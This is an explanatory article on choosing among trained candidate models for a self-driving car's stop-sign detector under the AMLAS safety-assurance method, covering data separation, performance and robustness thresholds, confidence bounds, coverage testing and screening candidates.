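# Choosing among many trained models against performance and robustness safety requirements

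## What is being chosen, and with which data

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a team that has trained several models decides which one to use. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. In supervised learning, developers give a learning algorithm many inputs with the right answers attached, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Developers also try different designs and settings, so a team can easily end up with dozens of models that perform about equally well but fail on different inputs. If a failure could injure someone, the team has to show other people why the model it picked is safe enough to use.

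Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for doing this, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets it out as instructions for engineers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example, a detector of road signs for a self-driving car. The detector draws a box around each object in the frames from a video camera and labels each box, for example "car" or "stop sign". Other software uses the labels to decide when to brake. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a stop sign where none exists, the car may brake and the car behind may hit it.

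In the example, the team trains many candidate models. Training is partly random, so each candidate is different. Several satisfy the safety requirements on the team's own test data, and the team has to choose which of these to release. The example is meant for teaching, and Paterson and colleagues report no measured scores for the candidates.

### Where the choice falls in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that the detector meets its safety requirements on UK roads. The team breaks this claim into smaller ones until each has evidence an assessor can inspect, such as a table of test results. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

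The stated environment matters as much as the evidence. Paterson and colleagues imagine a team whose pictures come from Germany but whose car will drive in the UK. The team has to find and remove pictures of signs that do not exist on British roads, because an excellent score on the unfiltered set would support a claim about German roads rather than British ones.

A team that follows AMLAS builds its safety case in six stages. It first decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the machine-learning component, then translates them into requirements on measurable properties of a model, and then gathers data that represent the conditions of use. In the fourth stage, model learning, the team trains candidates, tests them and chooses one. The chosen model then undergoes independent verification, and finally the team installs it in the vehicle and checks that it still meets the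 requirements there. A failure in verification can send the team back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. Paterson and colleagues wrote the method mainly for conventional supervised learning, such as image classification, and a footnote in their paper excludes generative models such as large language models.

In the fourth stage, the team chooses only the trained model. Hawkins and colleagues use "component" only for the model together with the hardware and software that run it. This distinction matters because that hardware and software can change the model's behaviour. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its internal numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat its verification tests on that version.

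### Who sees which data, and when

Conventional software starts from a detailed written specification. In machine learning, examples largely replace the specification, so what a test result means depends on who saw the test examples beforehand. Hawkins and colleagues require three separate data sets.

| Data set | Who uses it | When | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data (training data and validation data) | The development team | While training and tuning each candidate | The model's internal numbers, and settings such as how confident it must be before it reports a sign |
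| Internal test data | The development team | Once a candidate is complete | Whether the candidate meets the requirements, and which passing candidate to choose |
| Verification data | A separate verification team | After the developers have judged the chosen model fit for release | Whether the chosen model meets the requirements on inputs that its developers have never seen |

The separation guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it learnt from and poorly on new ones. Validation data give some protection because the algorithm does not learn from them directly. But developers adjust settings until the validation score looks good, and that score then overstates how well the settings will work elsewhere. Internal test data are used neither for training nor for adjusting settings. Hawkins and colleagues count exposing these data to the development process as data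 leakage.

Even so, internal test data influence what the team does next. In one of their examples, developers trace a disappointing test result to pictures taken in bright sunlight and consider collecting more of them. The team also uses the same scores to choose the winning candidate, which makes that candidate look better than it is.

Developers never see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a developer who knows of a specific failure can find a model that avoids it but may be no better at avoiding others of the same kind. They want the verification team to look for realistic ways of breaking the model. Paterson and colleagues suggest testing it on partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

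*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022) is a published safety case that uses this division. It applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The developers divided the simulated pedestrians by appearance. The development data contained a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in a business suit. The internal test data contained a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child, and neither of the other sets included a child. The developers trained the model on about 80% of the development images and used the remaining 27,843 as validation data to set the confidence level at which the model reports a pedestrian. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model led the verification. However, the paper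 describes training only one pedestrian detector, so the internal test data weren't used to choose between candidates.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar process with two data sets rather than three. Developers have only the training set while they build the model, and independent testers verify it on the other. To compare candidates, developers therefore have to hold back part of the training set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, often in a simulator. Fixed data sets do not suit that kind of learning, so the adapted version uses three plans instead, for training, internal testing and verification.

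The words "validation" and "test" have different meanings in different sources. Many machine-learning papers use "test set" for the data kept untouched until the end, which serve the same purpose as verification data in AMLAS. In medicine, "external validation" often means testing a finished model on patients from another hospital, whereas AMLAS uses validation data during development. Hawkins and colleagues also use "validating" to mean checking that requirements and data sets are adequate, and they call the part of the verification data that bears on one requirement "test data". Readers can learn little from a data set's label without knowing who had access to the data before the test.

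### Performance and robustness

Hawkins and colleagues insist on two kinds of safety requirement for every model. A performance requirement sets the threshold that a measured score, such as the share of stop signs the model detects, must reach. Robustness is the model's ability to keep performing well when inputs differ somewhat from its training data, for instance because of the weather or a failing sensor, and a robustness requirement states the variations under which performance must hold up.

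Performance and robustness requirements both have to concern outputs that matter for safety, and a general accuracy figure may not. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign. Misreading it as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but plain accuracy counts the two errors equally.

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues use the same metric and threshold in both requirements, so robustness amounts to performance on harder pictures. They list six features that can vary: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the view something obscures, and damage. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible. A test set of ordinary size covers only a sample of these, and a good average over the sample may hide a bad result in, say, heavy fog.

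### How far a score can stray by chance

Suppose a candidate's true detection rate is 95%, meaning it would detect 95% of all the stop signs it could encounter in some stated conditions. On a test of 2,000 images, it will seldom detect exactly 1,900, because the sample may happen to contain slightly more or fewer difficult images than usual. The resulting gap between the score and the true rate is sampling error.

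Its usual size is easy to work out. Write p for the true rate and n for the number of images. If the images are independent, the number of detections follows a binomial distribution, whose variance is np(1 − p). Dividing the number of detections by n turns it into a share and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the true rate:

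standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true rate of p = 0.95 and n = 2,000 test images, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000) ≈ 0.0049, or about 0.49 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such tests give a score within two standard errors of the true rate, so this candidate would usually score between 94.0% and 96.0%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, because the formula takes the square root of n.

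After a test, the team knows the score but not p. It can put the score in place of p in the formula and calculate a lower confidence bound, which estimates how low the true rate might plausibly be. The bound is calculated so that it lies below the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%. For a test this large, the score minus 1.645 standard errors is a fair approximation. A candidate that detects 1,900 of 2,000 signs scores 95.0% and has a lower bound of 94.2% (an exact binomial calculation gives 94.1%). A candidate that detects 1,920 scores 96.0% and has a lower bound of about 95.3%. Only the second result supports, at that level of confidence, a claim that the true rate exceeds 95%. This holds only if the team singled out the model before the test, because choosing a model by its score biases the score upwards.

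The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. A team can violate this assumption without noticing, because a car approaching a stop sign films it in many similar frames. If 2,000 frames came from only 100 signs, with 20 frames each, and the detector found any given sign either in all of its frames or in none, the test would contain only 100 independent results. The standard error would then be 2.2 percentage points. Borg and colleagues kept all frames from one video sequence together so that near-copies of training images would not appear in the validation data. Frames within a single data set can still be dependent, however, so the team also needs separate encounters with separate signs.

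A small standard error also doesn't show that the pictures are of the right kind, because two thousand German road scenes give the same standard error wherever the car will drive.

### An illustrative pool of 100 candidates

In an invented example, a team has trained 100 candidate stop-sign detectors. Its internal test data contain 2,000 independent images of stop signs in ordinary conditions and another 2,000 in varied conditions, with rain, fog, glare, darkness and partly covered or damaged signs. The team requires a candidate to detect at least 95% of the signs in each group, which is 1,900 out of 2,000. The threshold on the ordinary images is the performance requirement, and the one on the varied images is the robustness requirement.

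The 95% figure matches a requirement in Paterson and colleagues that the detector correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. They derive this requirement from an analysis of how the vehicle drives and brakes. The invented pool is simpler than their example because it has one image per sign and leaves out false detections and misplaced signs, for which they set separate requirements. Its 2,000 varied images, spread over 1,728 combinations of conditions, would give little more than one image per combination, so the robustness score is an average over many kinds of difficulty.

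For a candidate whose true detection rate is 95%, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, or about ten images in each group of 2,000. Two candidates with the same true rate could therefore detect 1,905 and 1,895 signs, and only the first would pass.

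## Writing the two requirements as tests with thresholds

### From a missed sign to a threshold

Safety engineers start from the accident they want to prevent, here a collision at a junction, so they first decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver and setting a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. Hawkins and colleagues list other sources for this limit, including existing systems, safety standards, and the views of experts and users. Legislation may not help much, since the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points out, gives no metrics or acceptability thresholds.

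The engineers then turn the limit into a probability of missing any one sign. With invented figures, if the limit is one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance, it may miss one sign in 200. But a car at 30 mph takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 180 frames in that time. The software that decides when to brake can combine these frames, so the detector may miss the sign in some of them. The number it may miss depends on that software, and how early it must detect the sign depends on the car's speed and its braking in the worst road conditions. Paterson and colleagues base their first requirement, the 95% of frames within 80 metres, on these factors and apply it to "any stop sign" on the car's path. They don't give the intermediate figures.

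A team has to decide what the 95% is a share of. Suppose one detector misses every sign in 5% of its frames, scattered along the approach, while another detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, both detectors have a 95% detection rate across all frames. A car using the first would probably stop every time, while a car using the second would fail to stop at one junction in 20. The words "any stop sign" suggest that the 95% applies to each sign separately, and the requirement only protects people if it is read that way.

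The second requirement is that, in each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists must be below 1%. At 30 frames a second, a detector that just meets this limit could still report more than 1,000 non-existent signs an hour. That is tolerable only if the braking software ignores isolated detections and the false ones are isolated, but an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause false detections in many consecutive frames. The third requirement is that the detector place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign on a motorway exit doesn't apply to cars that stay on the motorway.

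A requirement can also directly limit how long an error may last. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The error in the car's sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

### Can one score replace three requirements?

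A detector outputs boxes drawn on an image, with no measurements in metres or information about junctions, so the team has to restate the component requirements in terms of those boxes. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with one performance requirement, that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. Their robustness requirement is that the detector meet the same threshold across the listed ranges of weather, lighting and sign condition.

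Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors. To calculate it, developers compare each box that the detector draws with the box that a human labeller drew round the sign. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two agree:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover together

Under a common rule, a detection is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and each sign can match only one detection. Any other detection is false, and any sign without a match is a miss. Two ratios follow:

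precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = signs detected / all signs

The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and its users discard detections below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lets in more false detections. Developers find the average precision by lowering the threshold step by step, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Mean average precision is the average of this area over all object classes, and stop signs are only one class. Some benchmarks also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is a harder test. The 0.90 requirement doesn't specify an IoU threshold, so the team has to add one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a strict 0.7 for a system that helps aircraft land.

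Paterson and colleagues favour mean average precision because it combines misses, false detections and location in one number. But a detector can score above 0.90 and still violate any of the three component requirements. Suppose it finds 92% of the signs, makes no false detections, and misses the other 8% at every threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.92. It passes the 0.90 minimum, although it misses more signs than the 95% requirement allows.

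A much higher average precision doesn't guarantee that a model can meet both requirements either. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 frames contain one stop sign each and another 1,000 contain none. The detector's 900 most confident detections are all correct. The next 30 are false, each in a different empty frame, and the remaining 100 signs come after them. The average precision is 0.997, but no threshold satisfies both requirements. Excluding the false detections limits recall to 90%, and any threshold low enough to reach 95% recall admits all 30, which is a false-detection rate of 3% on the empty frames.

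Location errors can also go unnoticed. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, point out that average precision gives a box that barely clears the IoU threshold the same credit as a perfect one. The same IoU can also mean a larger location error when the sign is farther away. Suppose the car judges a sign's distance from its apparent size, and the detector draws a box that contains the sign but is 10% too wide and 10% too high. The IoU is 1/1.21, or 0.83, at any distance. The car would place a sign 10 metres away about 0.9 metres too near, which is within the limit, but it would place a sign 80 metres away about 7.3 metres too near.

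Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the 0.90 threshold by calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU poor enough to violate the threshold also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. The safety case needs evidence that every detector the test accepts places signs within 1.2 metres, but this calculation would show only that every detector the test rejects fails to do so.

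Real detectors also rank differently by average precision than they do at a fixed threshold. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model that located apples most precisely made 920 false detections at a low confidence threshold. YOLOv10n made 745 and had the best balance of precision and recall.

It is safer to choose the confidence threshold at which the detector will run and test each component requirement at that threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, uses validation data to choose a separate threshold for each trained model. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the highest workable threshold varied greatly between training runs of the same design, which supports this practice. For lane detection, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues set separate minimums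 for accuracy (0.889), recall (0.910) and precision (0.995), as well as a limit on location error. Mean average precision is still useful for tracking progress during training, but a warning from Hawkins and colleagues applies to its use as an acceptance test. They expect over-reliance on a single measure to produce systems that meet the criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

### Measuring robustness

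The robustness requirement in the stop-sign example could mean that the score holds on average over the listed conditions or that it holds in every one of them. A model can pass under one reading and fail under the other. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 varied images in the illustrative pool show heavy fog, and a candidate detects half of the signs in those images and 98% in the rest. It detects 1,912 signs overall, or 95.6%, so it passes on average but fails in heavy fog.

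An average also depends on how often each condition appears in the test set. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) weights inputs by how often the system will meet them in use, so the result estimates the probability of failure on a random input. This predicts the total number of failures well, but it doesn't show whether they happen close together. Fog can last for hours, so a car that cannot find signs in fog may miss several on one journey.

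*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by attaching a stated set of conditions to each performance requirement. The team can then judge the detector by its worst condition, which would expose the failure in fog. But a good detector can score low in some condition by chance. If a detector has a true rate of 97% in each of 100 conditions and is tested on 100 images of each, the probability that it scores below 95% in at least one condition is 99.98%. A team that looked only at the lowest score would almost certainly reject this detector, even though it is good enough in every condition. Each condition therefore needs its own large sample. Snow, which is not on the list in the stop-sign example, stays untested however the team combines the scores.

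The team should measure all of this at the confidence threshold it will use on the road. Developers often choose that threshold on ordinary images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that chose it this way and then tested in other conditions. It concludes that neither method guarantees a miss rate in those conditions.

A third approach is to plot performance against the strength of a disturbance. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, simulate haze by mixing every pixel with a single haze colour:

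new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

The haze strength ε runs from 0, where the picture is unchanged, to 1, where only the haze colour remains. The researchers tested six models that classify small pictures of German speed-limit signs. Without haze, the best model was right 98.8% of the time and the runner-up 98.4%, but the runner-up did better once ε exceeded about 0.7, and also when the researchers changed the contrast. One of the simpler models coped fairly well with haze but badly with contrast. A good accuracy curve for one disturbance is therefore weak evidence about another, and it leaves combinations of disturbances untested.

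For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues draw an illustrative curve in which mean average precision falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. If normal driving never brings fog that thick, they would argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement. That argument requires someone to establish what fog on a real road corresponds to ε = 0.5. The formula spreads haze evenly over the picture, but real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one, so no single value of ε describes a foggy street.

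Tests also cover only the haze levels that someone tries. Paterson, Wu and colleagues repeatedly halve the range of levels to find where a model fails, and this can miss an earlier failure. For one picture, the search found an error at ε = 0.365, but a mathematical check found one at 0.0723. Between the two, the model had returned to the right answer. The check expresses the network and the haze formula as a set of constraints. A solver then looks for any haze level, up to a stated limit, at which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If there is none, the model is proved locally robust for that picture up to that limit.

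The proof covers every level of haze in the range, but only for the one picture. Paterson, Wu and colleagues attempted it for 30 pictures at a time and only with their smallest models. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. Most proofs of this kind concern tiny changes to individual pixels, and a model's tolerance of those is a poor guide to how it handles weather. For one speed sign, the first of two models tolerated a third as much pixel change as the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525). Dong and colleagues say that averaging these all-or-nothing results over many pictures can mislead, so they prefer to estimate the share of small variations around each picture that cause an error.

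### How many images each condition needs

Suppose the team wants evidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination of conditions. If its true rate were exactly 95%, it would detect n independent signs without a miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 signs and 0.048 for 59, so 59 signs without a miss are enough to show 95% detection with 95% confidence. With one miss the team needs 93 signs, and with two it needs 124.

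The 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example need 101,952 images at 59 each. This total is optimistic because it assumes the detector finds the sign in every image. To have a 90% chance of doing that, the detector could miss only about one sign in a million. Paterson and colleagues require data that represent each viable combination, but a single image of each would meet that requirement as worded and show very little.

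Removing impossible combinations can still leave a very large number. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues sort the things that can degrade a camera's picture into five groups. In the group that covers use and wear, they cut 144 combinations to 108 by excluding contradictory ones. Combining conditions across all five groups would still give about 81 million. They combine conditions only within each group and leave choosing the most critical situations to future work.

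A team can instead pool combinations and make claims about one feature at a time. Each image counts towards one level of each of the six features, so 236 well-spread images could supply at least 59 for each of the 21 levels. A clean result in heavy fog would then support a claim about heavy fog averaged over whatever rain, glare and damage the images contained, but not a claim about heavy fog combined with a half-hidden sign.

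Pairwise coverage goes further by requiring the test set to contain every pair of levels from different features, such as heavy fog with a half-hidden sign. Fog and rain alone form 16 of the 183 pairs, and each image shows only one of those 16, so 59 images of every pair take at least 944 images. That is feasible, but dangerous combinations of three conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, can still go untested. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) also found little evidence that coverage rules find faults. Earlier studies had used such rules to keep test sets manageable without measuring how many faults the sets revealed. Pairwise coverage is probably best as a base, to which the team adds at least 59 images of each combination that experts consider especially dangerous.

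All these numbers refer to independent images, which successive frames of one sign are not. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent images to which a set of frames is equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number per sign, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same sign. With 20 frames per sign, 2,000 frames carry about as much information as 690 independent images if ρ is 0.1, and 190 if ρ is 0.5. Synthetic images raise the same problem. Paterson and colleagues add artificial examples where pictures of heavy rain are scarce, but adding four levels of rain to one photograph produces four images of the same sign.

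The simplest remedy is to score each approach to a sign once, by whether the detector found the sign in enough frames for the car to stop. The team then needs a limit on failed approaches. For the invented limit of one missed sign in 200, the team would need 598 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it.

### Passing on the score or on the lower bound

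The pass rule in the illustrative pool uses the observed score. On either group of 2,000 images, a candidate with a true rate just below 95% would pass about half the time, and one with a true rate of 94.5% would pass about 18% of the time.

The alternative is to require the lower confidence bound, roughly the score minus 1.645 standard errors, to reach 95%. The candidate then needs an observed score of about 95.8%, or 1,915 signs. An exact binomial calculation raises this to 1,917. With this threshold, a candidate with a true rate of 95% or less passes at most 5% of the time. Good candidates also fail more often, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about one test in three. Testing on more images lowers the required score, to about 95.4% with 8,000 images.

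A team whose safety case claims a true rate of at least 95% should therefore apply the lower bound to the performance and robustness requirements separately. A single model that has to pass both tests needs no further correction, because an unacceptable model violates at least one requirement and would still have to pass the test for it. A team that tests many models needs a stricter rule.

A team can use the bootstrap to find a confidence interval for mean average precision, because the binomial formula applies only to simple shares of successes. The team draws images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) repeats this 1,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of results. In its example, recall averages 89% and the interval runs from 87% to 91%.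 If the requirement were 88%, the average would meet it but the lower end of the interval would not. If the test set contains several frames of each sign, the team should draw signs with all their frames rather than individual frames. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) cautions that the interval assumes the tested system is exactly the one that will go into use.

### Fixing the thresholds before seeing results

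If a team sets the threshold at 94.5% after seeing a score of 94.6%, the model could not have failed the test. The 95% threshold in the stop-sign example came from the car's braking and decision software, and a low test score doesn't change either of them.

The lane-detection case shows how validation results can influence a threshold. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues used a model of how errors persist from frame to frame to derive a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but then settled on 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and offline validation results. Other safeguards can justify a lower threshold if the hazard analysis shows how much risk they remove, but validation results cannot, because they show how well the model performs rather than how well it needs to perform.

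After seeing the results, a team could make a model pass without changing the threshold. It could merge heavy fog with light fog so that the combined group passes, or keep adding images until the lower bound happens to clear 95%. Before testing, the team should therefore also write down the IoU threshold, the method for choosing the confidence threshold, the grouping of conditions, the number of images and the pass rule. If a requirement later turns out to be wrong, for instance because the engineers learn that the car brakes better than they assumed, the team should redo the hazard analysis, record its reasons, and test against the new threshold on images it has not yet used.

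## Training the candidates, screening them and choosing one

### Where the candidates come from

Developers usually begin with a type of model that has worked on a similar problem. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a family of object detectors that other teams have used in self-driving cars. They suggest starting from a network built for an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles encounter similar scenes and the new detector will train faster as a result. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call this initial choice of model type "model selection" in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, although elsewhere the phrase usually means picking one of several finished models.

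The team then varies the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers fix before training, such as how far the algorithm adjusts the model's numbers at each step. Ashmore and colleagues report no clear consensus on how to choose them. Some teams keep the default values, some rely on experience or trial and error, and some use another learning algorithm to search for good ones. Each combination gives a new candidate, and so does a change in the training data, such as adding foggy pictures. Changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the training examples, can also produce a new candidate.

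Changing the seed can affect a model's robustness more than its ordinary performance. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained one image classifier with eight seeds. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, while its accuracy on artificially degraded pictures ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. Training each promising design with several seeds is therefore worthwhile.

The choice of training pictures can matter far more than the choice of seed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a YOLO model to detect drones, using three seeds on clear pictures only and three on an equal mix of clear and artificially fogged pictures. In moderate fog, the models trained on clear pictures had a mean average precision of 0.088, and those trained on the mix had 0.408. Within each group,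 the seeds differed by only about 0.01. A team that needs robust candidates should therefore train them on the conditions they must handle, since even a hundred seeds trained only on clear pictures would probably include no good detector for fog.

### Tuning the candidates and freezing the list

The team tunes its candidates on validation data and discards the weak ones. Ashmore and colleagues allow pictures to move between the training and validation sets from one round to the next. This does not harm the later tests, because both sets are development data. However, no picture may move into or out of the internal test data.

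The validation data should contain difficult conditions as well as ordinary ones. In clear air, the fog-trained drone detector scored 0.515 and the other version 0.567. A team that ranked the two only on clear pictures would have discarded the fog-trained version, which did almost five times as well in moderate fog. It is safer to discard a candidate only if it falls clearly short of a requirement or if another candidate is better in both ordinary and difficult conditions.

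A good validation score doesn't show that a candidate will pass. Levy Birkental and colleagues report a validation score of 0.698 for one run of the clear-trained detector, but the detector's three runs averaged 0.567 on test pictures. The validation clips came from the same videos as the training clips, while the test clips came from different videos.

After tuning, the team freezes the list of candidates. It stores each model's file and everything else that affects the output, including how the software prepares each picture and the confidence threshold for reporting a sign. The same network with two confidence thresholds counts as two candidates, because one will miss more signs and the other will raise more false alarms. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed.

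The team then runs every frozen candidate once on the internal test data. If the computer crashes, the team may repeat the run and record the repeat, but it may not repeat a run because the score was disappointing. This rule is stricter than AMLAS, in which Hawkins and colleagues let developers create and test models many times in search of the best one. Repeated testing lets each round of results influence the next round of training, so the internal test data gradually become a second set of validation data.

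### Screening six candidates

Suppose a team has frozen six candidates, A to F (all figures here are illustrative). The internal test data contain 2,000 ordinary pictures of stop signs, 2,000 in varied conditions, and 2,000 pictures without a stop sign. A candidate has to detect at least 1,917 signs in each of the first two groups, the number at which the lower confidence bound reaches 95%. The performance requirement also calls for a false-alarm rate below 1%. By the same reasoning, a candidate may raise at most 12 false alarms, because a detector with a true rate of 1% would raise 12 or fewer in only about 4% of such tests.

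| Candidate | Ordinary signs detected | Varied signs detected | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,990 | 1,870 | 5 | Fails the robustness requirement |
| B | 1,910 | 1,921 | 8 | Fails the performance requirement |
| C | 1,962 | 1,930 | 9 | Passes |
| D | 1,950 | 1,926 | 11 | Passes |
| E | 1,946 | 1,940 | 2 | Passes |
| F | 1,971 | 1,919 | 6 | Passes |

Candidate B is unusual because it does slightly better in varied conditions than in ordinary ones, which could happen if its developers trained it mostly on bad weather. It detects 95.5% of the ordinary signs, but that isn't enough to support a claim of 95%. When both requirements have the same pass mark, most failures will look like A's, because bad weather makes signs harder to find.

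The team might be tempted to merge the two detection scores into a weighted average. Suppose it expects a fifth of all signs to appear in varied conditions, so it gives the ordinary score a weight of 80% and the varied score 20%:

average for A = 0.8 × 1,990 + 0.2 × 1,870 = 1,966

average for F = 0.8 × 1,971 + 0.2 × 1,919 = 1,960.6

A has the highest average of the six, although it fails the robustness requirement. With these weights, an extra 0.25 percentage points on ordinary pictures makes up for one point lost on varied ones. Separate thresholds would rule A out, because a surplus on one test can't make up for a shortfall on the other. Equal weights would have put C first, so averaging also makes the choice depend on weights that the team may have no firm basis for.

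If a fifth of signs do appear in varied conditions, A will miss fewer signs in total than F, about 170 in 10,000 compared with about 197. But most of A's misses will be in varied conditions, where it misses 6.5% of signs and the requirement allows 5%. A robustness requirement is meant to protect people on the road in those conditions. A team that cares only about the total should argue for using it when the team writes the requirements, so that safety engineers can object before anyone knows which model would benefit.

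### When no candidate passes

If A and B had been the only candidates, the team would have had nothing to release. Hawkins and colleagues would then have the team return to the data stage, the requirements stage or both. They warn that a trained model is harder to repair than conventional software, because developers can seldom tell from a failed test what to change. Ashmore and colleagues have the developers write a "performance deficit report" to tell the people who manage the data what needs fixing.

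The pattern of failures helps to decide which step to go back to. With A and B, the obvious step is to train new candidates on a mixture of weather between the two. If every candidate fails on the same kind of picture, such as signs against a low sun, the training data probably contain too few pictures of that kind.

More data may not help if the camera cannot see the sign. In the thickest fog that Levy Birkental and colleagues simulated, even the fog-trained detector scored only 0.093, although half of its training pictures contained fog. The team then has to reconsider the requirement. The manufacturer could stop the car from driving itself in thick fog, or add a sensor that works in it. Either change alters the hazard analysis and may justify a different requirement for the detector. In all these cases, the next round of candidates needs new internal test pictures, because the team has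 learnt from the candidates' failures on the old ones.

### Dropping the candidates that another one beats

Four of the six candidates pass. C detects more signs than D in both groups and raises fewer false alarms, so on these criteria there is no reason to choose D. C, E and F are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. C does better than F on varied pictures but worse on ordinary ones. E is the best on varied pictures and has the fewest false alarms, but it misses more signs in ordinary pictures than the others do.

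Whether a model is Pareto-optimal depends on which criteria the team counts. If D were a third the size of C and the car's computer had little memory to spare, the team would count size as well, and D would also be Pareto-optimal. Paterson and colleagues accept developers considering such practical matters if they show that their decisions don't compromise the safety requirements.

This step removes hardly any candidates when there are many criteria. In a pool of 100 candidates whose scores on different criteria are unrelated, an average of about five will be Pareto-optimal with two criteria, but more than 90 will be with ten. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces these numbers, but a team with many criteria still shouldn't expect only a few candidates to remain.

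Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which dropping beaten models eliminates none of the candidates. A model has to sort objects into ten classes with a minimum accuracy for each. Five candidates meet every minimum, and each is better than the others on one particular class. Someone therefore has to decide which classes matter most, and that may change when the vehicle moves from the countryside into a town. Accuracy on cyclists might matter more in town, for instance, and accuracy on farm animals in the countryside. If one model has to serve both places, the team needs to know how much the vehicle will drive in each.

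### Choosing among the rest

One way to decide is to estimate the harm that each model would cause:

expected harm = missed signs × harm per miss + false alarms × harm per false alarm

We can apply this to the four passing candidates by again assuming that a fifth of signs appear in varied conditions, and that the car meets ten scenes without a stop sign for every scene with one. The table below also shows each candidate's margin over the 1,917 mark, in signs, for the group where that margin is smaller.

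| Candidate | Misses per 10,000 signs | False alarms per 100,000 scenes without a sign | Smaller margin over the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 222 | 450 | 13 |
| D | 274 | 550 | 9 |
| E | 276 | 100 | 23 |
| F | 197 | 300 | 2 |

F makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms than C, so it causes less expected harm however the two errors are weighted. Compared with E, F has 79 fewer misses but 200 more false alarms, so F is the better choice if a miss does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (200/79). To choose between E and F, the team only has to judge whether the ratio of harms is above 2.5. Many engineers would say it is, since a miss may send the car into crossing traffic.

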